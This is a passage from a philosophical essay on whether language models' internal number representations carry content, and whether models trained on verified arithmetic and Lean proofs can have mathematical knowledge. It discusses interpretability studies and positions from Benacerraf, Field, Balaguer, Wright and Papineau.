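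Their main experiment tested whether the model uses a structure it clearly has. Llama represents the months in a circle, so it could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around. Instead, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the relevant state from the sum 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred the state from the month question into a sum, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Transfers into sums produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, including those where the model answered 114 instead of 14. We would expect this ambiguity from circles that repeat every hundred numbers or fewer.

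The circle of months mirrors the addition of months, but the model doesn't use it to add them. Under Shea's condition, it is therefore not a structural representation of that addition, though the model might use it for something else. We could not have learned this from the shape of the states alone.

### When the pattern comes from the data

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, give another reason not to rely on shapes. They looked for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers and found them in every language model and set of word statistics they examined. The patterns even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often, so the count rises and falls every ten numbers.

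They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could identify a number's last digit from the network's state for that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored around 0. The LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but its states for numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the classifier could not use the pattern.

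The patterns also depend on how we write numbers. Remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were easy to read off from networks that learned six-digit addition in base 10, and remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 were easy to read off from networks that learned it in base 15. This doesn't show that the states are about numerals, the written signs, instead of numbers. A remainder on division by 10 is a fact about a number however we write it. Feucht's month question also contains neither "8" nor "14", yet the model still builds the state that it would use for 8 + 6, so that state isn't about digits on the page.

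The evidence for multiplication is weaker. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two models to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits of the answer but around 10% on the middle digits. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. In 17 × 24, 7 × 4 = 28, so the answer ends in 8. The middle digits depend on several products and carries. A model that knew only the shortcut for the last digit would have states about remainders on division by 10. Reasoning models can avoid the difficulty by writing out steps such as "340 + 68", which only require addition.

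None of these studies compares a model's number representations before and after training on verified answers. Researchers who trained models on arithmetic gave them correct answers to imitate rather than rewarding the models' own attempts. GPT-J dates from 2021, before the industry adopted verified reward, so its helix must have come from text. A direct test would fit a helix to a model's number representations before and after GRPO training, then repeat Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacements to see whether training changed the helix or only made the model rely on it more.

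### Why resemblance doesn't settle what a state is about

Suppose we find a network that uses an internal clock to do arithmetic modulo 7. Is the clock thereby about remainders? The mathematician Max Newman raised the basic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things has any structure we like, as long as it contains enough things.

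We can label seven coins 0 to 6 and say that coin 3 "combined with" coin 5 gives coin 1, and so on for all 49 pairs. The coins then mirror addition modulo 7, but all we have learned about them is that there are seven. If a mapping and a matching operation were enough for content, the coins would be about remainders, and so would any seven neurons.

Shea's condition answers this part of the objection. Nothing happens to the coins when we "combine" them, whereas the network does produce one state from two others, and its answers get worse when we damage the states. So we can't have made the operation up.

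But this settles only the side of the match that is inside the network. The clock also mirrors the days of the week and the seven rotations that leave a regular seven-sided figure looking the same. It even mirrors the remainders in more than one way. We can multiply every label by 3 and keep the remainder:

| Position on the clock | 0° | 51° | 103° | 154° | 206° | 257° | 309° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
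| Usual label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| New label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The two positions that we added before, 154° and 257°, now stand for 2 and 1. Their sum is at 51°, which now stands for 3, so the addition is still correct. Every other sum is also correct under the new labels. Exactly six labellings work like this, including the usual one. Once we choose what the usual position for 1 stands for, addition determines the rest, because 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and so on. We can choose any number except 0, which would make every position stand for 0.

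Riemenschneider and Frank show that more labellings are possible if a network has separate symbols for the numbers in questions and in answers. We can raise every number in a question by 1 and every answer by 2, which turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 4 + 6 = 3, another correct sum modulo 7. Combining such shifts with the six multiplications gives 42 labellings.

Ordinary addition leaves much less freedom. The natural numbers can't be relabelled without breaking addition, because 1 is the only number above 0 that isn't the sum of two numbers above 0. It has to keep its label, and so do 2, 3 and the rest, which are sums of 1s. But we can still map the states onto a different collection. If every state stands for double its usual number, 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16, which is also true. The states mirror addition among the even numbers just as well as among all the natural numbers.

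### How further operations narrow the choice

Multiplication rules out the doubled reading, because 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 6 × 10 = 30, which is false. It also rules out every relabelling of the clock. With the new labels in the table, 1 × 1 = 1 becomes 3 × 3 = 3, but 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

Riemenschneider and Frank tested whether further operations have a similar effect inside a network. They trained each network to calculate in two "languages" that had different symbols for the same 113 numbers, with no translations between them. Some networks learned only addition modulo 113, some learned subtraction, and some also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. The researchers then measured how closely the internal states for the same answer in the two languages matched in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The figures in each row are averages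 over 20 networks.

| What the networks learned | Labellings that keep every answer right | Answers with the same label in all of them | Match for answer 0 | Match for other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 1 | All | 0.88 | 0.84 |

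The networks that learned only addition were accurate in both languages and used nearly the same part of their internal activity for both, but the two languages matched states to numbers differently. Learning subtraction fixed the state for 0, since any number minus itself is 0. Learning to pick the larger number fixed the order, and then nearly all the states matched across the two languages. Learning addition twice, as two separate tasks, made no difference, so the improvement came from the new relation rather than extra practice.

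The match wasn't perfect even when only one labelling remained. When the researchers had the last group of networks answer in the other language's symbols, the networks chose the right number only 12.5% of the time, though that is far above the 0.9% expected by chance. So a task can rule out every alternative labelling without the network's states being arranged to fit the one that remains.

These networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, but the counts of labellings apply to rewards too. A relabelling that keeps every equation true also preserves every match between the model's answers and the answer key. So no number of rewards for addition modulo 113 could determine which remainder a state stands for.

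### Choosing among the candidates by use

We can combine resemblance and success by using resemblance to list what a state could be about, then asking which candidate would explain the system's success in everything it does with the state. For example, the state that Llama forms for "six months after August" could stand for the number 14 or for February. Only the number 14 explains why the same state also produces 14 in a sum, and it still explains the answer "February", because the fourteenth month counted from the start of one year is February of the next. We found the content of the tiler's beliefs in the same way, except that here researchers moved the state from one task to another instead of waiting for it to recur.

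The combined view also makes sense of errors. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama often answers incorrectly when the count of months runs past the end of the year. For "twenty months after October", it gets the month wrong, but transferring its state into an addition problem shows that it had often computed 30. When the month was wrong, 63% of the transfers still gave the right sum. In those cases the state for the sum was true, and the model failed afterwards, when it converted 30 to June. If we judged the state only by whether the final answer earned a reward, we would wrongly call it false.

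Resemblance also helps with the checker reading. Suppose an answer key is right about everything except 17 × 24, which it lists as 406. The true products for 16, 17 and 18 rise by 24 each time (384, 408, 432), but the key has 384, 406 and 432, so its entries don't mirror multiplication. If a network computes its answers with an operation that does mirror multiplication, they resemble the true products exactly and the key's entries only roughly. Taking reward as success favoured reading the answers as about the key, but adding resemblance favours reading them as about the products, at least for networks that calculate. Resemblance doesn't help with a network that stores each answer separately, because such a network has no operation that could mirror multiplication. It also doesn't distinguish a correct product from Lean's verdict, because Lean's numerals mirror arithmetic too.

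### What stays open

Resemblance and use together still leave some choices of interpretation open. The first concerns large numbers. Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums of numbers below 1,000 whose totals were also below 1,000. Those sums have the same totals under ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111. The training data therefore did not distinguish these readings, and the structure the networks learned varied with their random starting values and the training algorithm. Rewards for small sums leave the same ambiguity, which is a milder form of the one between plus and quus. Longer sums with carries would distinguish these three readings but would not rule out every version of quus. A match on finitely many states could not rule out nonstandard numbers either.

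The other choice would remain even with unlimited training. Multiplication ruled out the doubled reading of the states only because we kept the usual meaning of "×". If we instead take "×" to mean "multiply, then halve", 17 × 24 = 408 means that 34 times 48, halved, is 816, which is true. Every other equation also comes out true, because we have changed the operation to fit the numbers.

A tiler needs 408 tiles to cover a floor, and 816 would be far too many, but this doesn't settle which number the tiler's belief is about. We can also take "there are 408 tiles" to say that the number of tiles is half of 816. The belief is true in the same circumstances under both readings, and every order for tiles succeeds or fails as before. The readings differ only over which number the state names. Some philosophers conclude that being 408 is just having its place in the sequence, between 407 and 409,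 in which case the two readings don't really disagree. Others think that numbers are particular objects, and they need to explain how anyone's states, a tiler's or a network's, could pick out one such object and not another.

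## How an artificial mind could know about abstract objects

Even if numbers are particular objects and a trained network's states refer to them, we would still have to explain how the network, or anyone else, could find out the truth about them. Numbers have no location and no effects, so nobody can observe them or physically interact with them. Philosophers have argued about this problem for human mathematicians since the 1970s, and much of the argument also applies to a model.

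### Benacerraf's dilemma

Paul Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, compares the sentence "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The first sentence is true because certain cities stand in a certain relation to New York. The second has the same grammar, so we would expect it to be true because certain numbers, such as 28, 496 and 8,128, stand in a certain relation to 17. The trouble then follows step by step:

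1. Sentences of the same form have the same kind of truth condition, whether they mention cities or numbers.
2. So mathematical truths are about objects such as numbers.
3. These objects are abstract, which means that they are outside space and time and have no causes or effects.
4. To know something, a person needs a causal connection with the things it is about.
5. So nobody knows any mathematics.

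Benacerraf doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks the argument shows that we have no single account of both mathematical truth and mathematical knowledge. His reason for the first premise is that we use the same words, such as "there are", and the same rules of inference whatever we are talking about. He illustrates the fourth with Hermione, who is holding a truffle but knows that it is one only if its being a truffle helps to explain why she believes it.

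Making truth a matter of proof would avoid the conclusion, since people can inspect proofs, but it runs into the other side of the dilemma. Sorting sentences by a rule and calling one group "true" doesn't show that they are true. Benacerraf imagines giving the label to sentences that contain an even number of a certain logical symbol. A checker also sorts sentences, so we would need a further argument that the ones it accepts are true.

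The fourth premise has few defenders today. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* reports several objections, including that it would rule out knowledge of the future. David Lewis argued that we need causal connections only to keep our beliefs accurate about facts that could have been different. If a shop had a different closing time, for example, the sign on its door would be different, and so would our belief. The product of 17 and 24 couldn't have been different, so a belief about it doesn't need such a connection. But someone who read "408" in a fortune cookie meets this standard as well as someone who multiplied. Giving up the fourth premise therefore leaves us without an explanation of why people get so much mathematics right.

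### Field's demand for an explanation

Hartry Field's 1989 version of the problem asks for that explanation and doesn't mention knowledge at all. For nearly every mathematical sentence "p", the following seems to hold:

If most mathematicians accept "p", then p.

Field thinks that anyone who believes in independent abstract objects owes an explanation of why mathematicians are so often right about them. Similarly, if someone could nearly always name the cards that a stranger in a sealed room was holding, we wouldn't put it down to luck.

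Proof supplies a large part of it. Mathematicians accept most theorems because they can validly derive them from axioms. What remains is a much shorter list:

If most mathematicians accept "p" as an axiom, then p.

Field also thinks we can explain why the accepted axioms are consistent, since mathematicians revise a system when they find a contradiction in it. Gottlob Frege, for example, revised his system for deriving arithmetic from logic after Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. But an axiom can be consistent and false, as we saw with the axiom that Lean is inconsistent. Field concludes that nobody could explain why the axioms are true of objects that never affect us, and that we therefore shouldn't believe in such objects.

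John Burgess and Gideon Rosen answer that the remaining coincidence is too small to need much explaining. It is between one fact, that the sets described by the standard axioms exist, and one belief, that they do, and a single true belief isn't a remarkable pattern. Øystein Linnebo considers what he calls the "Boring Explanation", which is that teachers pass on true axioms and their students deduce further truths from them. This explains well how students get things right, but it assumes that the axioms are true. Students at a school that taught false axioms could learn them and deduce consequences from them in the same way.

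### From human axioms to a model's weights

We have to ask how a model's states come to be about numbers, and then why so many of those states are true.

Benacerraf favours a causal theory of both reference and knowledge. On a causal theory of reference, somebody names a thing and other people learn the name from one another. A model might join this chain through text, since it gets the word "prime" from writers who learned it from earlier writers. But the chain needs a beginning, and nobody named the number 17 by pointing at it. Burgess and Rosen reply that these theories explain how people pass names on but leave open how the names were first given.

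An idea that Papineau took from Ramsey could explain how a mind begins to think about abstract objects. The claim that there are objects with the properties of numbers uses the same "there are" that people use for tiles and caterpillars. Papineau concludes that his theory of content covers mathematics, because mathematical claims get their content from ordinary vocabulary that affects how people act. This works for a model only if its "there are" already has content from text or tasks about ordinary things. A network trained only on Lean code and verdicts probably could not begin this way.

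The second question has a longer answer, because several steps lie between a mathematician's decision about axioms and a model's answer.

| Link | What it contributes | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians settle on axioms | They drop axioms that lead to contradictions | A consistent axiom that is false |
| People write answer keys and program kernels | Products that somebody worked out, and rules that lead from truths only to truths | A false starting point |
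| Training rewards outputs that pass | Mistakes in calculation and deduction cost reward | Whatever every accepted output takes for granted |
| The model's weights (its adjustable numerical values) keep the result | The same procedures answer new questions | Whatever the training left in place |

Each step in training a model on verified proofs is an ordinary causal process that requires no contact with abstract objects. The proof checker's kernel is a program running on a computer, its verdict changes the model's weights, and the weights produce the next proof. This process explains why the model deduces well, because invalid steps lose reward, but it doesn't explain why the axioms are true, because every accepted proof relies on them and the reward doesn't depend on their truth.

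Training does add some evidence that the axioms are consistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a model that found one could prove any statement, and its score would jump to 100%. Training therefore favors finding contradictions at least as strongly as a working mathematician's incentives do. If millions of attempts produce no such jump, either the axioms are consistent or the shortest contradiction is very hard to reach. By Field's reasoning, though, consistency was the part we could already explain.

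Linnebo proposes a way to test the link between a belief and its truth even when the truth couldn't have been otherwise. Like Stalnaker, he considers the sentence that states the truth, and asks whether people would still have accepted it if it had meant something else. Beliefs about products pass this test, because if "×" had meant something else, the answer key would have been different and the AI would have learned different answers. An axiom about infinite sets is harder to test, because it is unclear what would have alerted mathematicians if "set" had stood for objects that don't obey it. A proof-checking kernel containing the axiom would still have accepted the same proofs.

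### Whether a model is worse placed than a student

Adam Morton points out in *learning by doing*, a draft paper on mathematical knowledge, that almost everyone's mathematical knowledge depends partly on instruction. A student usually accepts an axiom, such as that every number has a successor, because a teacher says so, much as a model accepts its axioms from the kernel.

But students also count things. In one of Morton's examples, you reach into a pocket, put three fingers on three coins, and find with your thumb that there are no more. You learn that there are three from what your hand can and can't do, without a teacher's approval. The mathematical part of R1-Zero's training included nothing like this, and the model had only descriptions of counting from the text it was trained on earlier.

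Deduction is different. Morton argues that the best test of mathematical knowledge is whether a belief is safe, meaning roughly that the same way of thinking wouldn't easily have led to a false conclusion. He imagines an amateur who solves a famous problem with a valid proof but would have accepted any of several fallacious ones just as readily. The amateur has a true belief and a good proof, yet doesn't seem to know the result.

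We can measure safety more directly in a model than in a student by asking it the same question many times. If it answers 408 in only 4 of 16 attempts, even the right attempts look like the amateur's. If it answers 408 every time and also gets similar products right, its method is safe. GRPO trains the model on these differences between attempts, so successful training makes its answers safer. A model that submits thousands of proofs until the kernel accepts one is more like the amateur with an excellent referee, since the accepted results are all theorems only because the kernel rejects the model's invalid proofs.

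Beliefs about axioms are less safe than beliefs about products for anyone, and perhaps least safe for a model. Mathematicians argued for decades before settling on the standard axioms of set theory, but a developer can replace one by editing a line in a file. A model that learned its axioms only from a proof checker's kernel could easily have learned different ones, and nothing in its training would have indicated that anything was wrong. A model that has also read the arguments for and against the axioms is about as well placed as a student who has read them, if it uses them to decide what to accept.

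Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, raise a different doubt, about what people can learn from a model's proofs. They argue that such proofs never give us properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that neither computer verification nor human checking supplies it. This is hard to accept when a kernel has checked every step, because the kernel does what a person could in principle do by hand, and a step's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Even if Tanswell and Berg are right about our justification, the model's own beliefs could still be safe.

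### Two flawless kernels

The axiom of choice shows how much a model inherits. The axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs. If they are pairs of shoes, we can select all the left shoes. Pairs of socks give us no such rule, but the axiom implies that a selection exists anyway.

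Suppose two developers build proof-checking kernels on the standard axioms of set theory other than the axiom of choice. The first adds the axiom of choice. The second adds an axiom saying that, for some infinite collection of pairs, no function chooses one member from each pair. Gödel and Cohen proved that if the shared axioms are consistent, both kernels' axioms are too. The developers then train identical models on the same list of statements, rewarding each model for proving or refuting them in its developer's kernel. When the list asks whether every collection of pairs has such a function, the first model proves that it does, the second refutes it, and both get full marks on this question and all the others.

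Neither extra axiom lets a kernel prove anything new about whole numbers, so the models agree about 17 × 24, primes and every order of tiles, and disagree only about infinite collections. We should also assume that each model relies on its axiom in ungraded work. Otherwise the second model might accept choice, as most mathematicians do, and write refutations only for the reward.

Traditional platonists hold that there is one universe of sets, in which the axiom of choice is either true or false. On this view, one of the models has false beliefs, but no reward could show which. The other model is right by luck, since its training would have gone just as smoothly with the opposite axiom. Some philosophers make the same argument about human mathematicians. If evolution would have given us our basic mathematical beliefs whether or not they were true, they say, our having them is no evidence for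 them.

Gödel held that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf objects that Gödel doesn't explain how this perception connects us with sets. The two models strengthen the objection. Each would find its own axiom as compelling as any other step it had relied on thousands of times, so finding an axiom compelling can't be a sign of its truth unless something other than training makes it compelling. On this view, a model's verified answers show that it knows what follows from its axioms, but its beliefs about infinite sets are true only if the developer chose true axioms.

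### If every consistent theory describes something

Mark Balaguer removes the luck with a view he calls plenitudinous platonism, on which every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Every consistent theory therefore truly describes some of these objects, and knowing that a theory is consistent is enough for mathematical knowledge. This answers Field directly, because we could explain why our theories are consistent, and on this view their consistency guarantees their truth.

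Both models are then right and don't disagree, because the first describes sets that obey the axiom of choice and the second describes sets that don't. A model's verified answers are truths about whichever objects fit its kernel's axioms. Beliefs about axioms become safe too, since a model that had learned another consistent axiom would have learned another truth. Justin Clarke-Doane thinks that explaining mathematicians' reliability means showing that their beliefs meet conditions like safety, and he argues that safety isn't much of a problem for mathematical beliefs.

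Papineau objects that a good story about Sherlock Holmes doesn't bring him into existence. Another objection comes from arithmetic. Suppose a third developer adds the axiom that the first kernel's rules allow a proof of 0 = 1. If those rules are consistent, the third kernel's axioms are too, so plenitude makes them true of some objects. The model will then answer that there is a proof of 0 = 1, which is true of "proofs" of nonstandard length that nobody could write down. But the answer is false of proofs of ordinary, finite length, which are the ones that matter to anyone asking whether the first kernel is safe to use.

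A defender can say that the model's mistake is to apply its theory to a question about ordinary proofs. This seems right, but it means that consistency alone doesn't give the model the beliefs we wanted. We need to know which objects its words are about, and a kernel's axioms can fit more than one kind of object. Plenitude is therefore more convincing about the socks, where it is unclear that either party is mistaken, than about whole numbers, where one party clearly could be.

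### Numbers from principles about counting

Another response is to keep the ordinary numbers but argue that they are easier to know about. Crispin Wright (1988), in *Why Numbers Can Believably Be*, defends an argument he attributes to Frege. Objects are whatever names and similar expressions stand for, and such an expression stands for something if it occurs in the right kind of true statement. Numerals work like names and occur in true statements such as "2 + 1 = 3". So numbers exist, and we can refer to them without contact with them.

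To explain how we know such statements, Wright starts with a simpler example. We can introduce talk of the directions of lines by stipulating that the direction of line *a* is the direction of line *b* exactly when *a* and *b* are parallel. Someone who can tell that two lines are parallel can then know that they have the same direction, although nobody has ever seen a direction by itself. The corresponding principle for numbers, usually called Hume's principle, is

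the number of Fs = the number of Gs exactly when we can pair the Fs with the Gs and have none left over.

With a logic that can also generalise over properties, this principle entails the standard axioms of arithmetic.

If this is right, a model needs no special contact with numbers either, but it does need to understand pairing and connect its numerals with it. Verified multiplication answers alone don't establish that connection, since a model could learn to turn "17 × 24" into "408" without connecting either to collections of things. Researchers could test for the connection by describing two collections too unusual to appear in any text, with their members paired one to one, and asking whether they have the same number of members. If a model reliably passed such tests, its verified answers would amount to knowledge of numbers in the full sense.

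The principle doesn't help with the two kernels, because it is about how many things there are, not about selecting one from each pair. Wright himself doubted whether truth in pure mathematics in general is substantial enough for his argument to establish that all its traditional objects exist. So both models could know arithmetic while the status of their opposed axioms stayed open.

Papineau objects that the two sides of Hume's principle don't mean the same thing. Saying that 17 tiles pair off with 17 hooks commits us to the existence of tiles and hooks. Adding that the number of tiles is the number of hooks commits us to the existence of a number as well. Defining electrons doesn't show that there are any, and the late nineteenth-century chemists who believed in atoms but not in electrons weren't contradicting themselves. Likewise, Hume's principle guarantees only that if there are numbers,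 collections have the same number when we can pair off their members.

Wright replies that a sentence can carry a commitment that its grammar doesn't show. "Hilary is a tenant" mentions only Hilary, but it can't be true unless Hilary rents something. Papineau thinks Wright still has to show that pairing carries a commitment of this kind. Training can't settle this disagreement, because a model that treats the two sides of the principle as equivalent would write the same answers and earn the same rewards as a model that takes the right side to be true and the left side to be a useful addition.

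### Mathematics as a useful fiction

Papineau and Field think people should accept mathematics, in the sense of using it freely, without believing it. Field argues that science can in principle describe the physical world without mentioning numbers, and that mathematics only shortens inferences that we could make by logic alone. For example, we could infer that 17 crates of 24 tiles hold 408 tiles by writing out a very long sentence that mentions the tiles one by one, but multiplication lets us do it in one line.

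The best-known objection to fictionalism comes from Willard Quine and Hilary Putnam. Physics uses numbers, for example to say that two particles are 5.77 metres apart, so if the success of physics supports its claims, it also supports the existence of numbers. Field replies that we can restate claims about distance as comparisons between stretches of space. Critics have found technical difficulties in extending this approach to the rest of physics, and in showing that mathematics never yields a physical conclusion that logic alone couldn't. Papineau's fictionalism depends on overcoming these difficulties, which he expects is possible.

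On Papineau's view, a model's verified answers show skill at working within a story that people find useful. The answer "408" is right in the way that "221B Baker Street" is right as Holmes's address. But Papineau also holds that mathematical claims are about numbers, so if the model's state behind "408" is a belief, it is about a number and isn't true. Training rewards that state for being useful, which doesn't depend on whether it is true.

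If there are no numbers, as fictionalists hold, then "every prime number is even" is true, because there are no primes to be exceptions. But it is false according to the answer key, and a model has to agree with the key to get the reward. So a fictionalist who adopts the fact reading has to say that the relevant fact is what holds in the standard story.

The two models are then experts in different stories, and neither is wrong as long as it accepts its axioms without believing them. Suppose instead that they believe them. If there are no collections, the first model's axiom of choice is true, because it begins with "every collection", and the second model's axiom is false, because it says that a certain collection exists. Nobody would count this as a success for the first model. But it is hard to say what would make either model believe its axioms rather than merely accept them. A person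 can show that they merely accept mathematics by adding that, strictly speaking, there are no numbers. A model can write that sentence too, but verified reward never depends on whether it would.

### A natural link through learned practice

Morton thinks we can keep a causal account of knowledge without supposing that numbers cause anything. He compares mathematical facts to laws of nature. Gravitation helps explain why a planet with a certain mass, position and speed follows one orbit rather than another, even though gravitation isn't an event that happened to the planet. We can see this by considering different planets, without imagining a universe that has no gravitation. In the same way, mathematical facts are background conditions on what people can do when they think. If a vet's list has five dogs and seven cats, nobody can count the animals correctly and reach eleven.

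He compares mathematical thinking with wrapping soft plastic around a solid object in the dark. We can't change the object, but we can find out its shape from how the plastic will and won't bend. Training on verified answers fits this picture well. The weights change according to which attempts succeed, and the pattern of success depends on mathematical facts that the model has no other contact with. No honest attempt at proving `17 * 24 = 406` has ever passed the kernel, and we can't explain why without mentioning the actual value of `17 * 24`. Morton extends the account to names. If somebody notices a constant ratio, calls it φ and teaches the name to others, what they can then do with the name depends on facts about the ratio.

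If he is right, a model's verified answers can be knowledge in the same sense as ours, and the model acquires that knowledge in a way we already understand. But a fictionalist can accept nearly all of this. The explanation of the failed proofs might need only the logical truth that 17 separate groups of 24 things make 408 things, which doesn't require numbers to exist. The account would then explain how a model comes to know facts about counting, but leave open whether there are any abstract objects.

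With the two kernels, both models were constrained by what follows from the axioms, but not by whether the axioms were true. Neither model ever failed because its own axiom was false, since each kernel accepted its axiom without a check. The first model could prove that the second kernel's axioms refute the axiom of choice, and the second could prove that the first kernel's axioms include it. Each could check the other's proofs and find no mistake in them.
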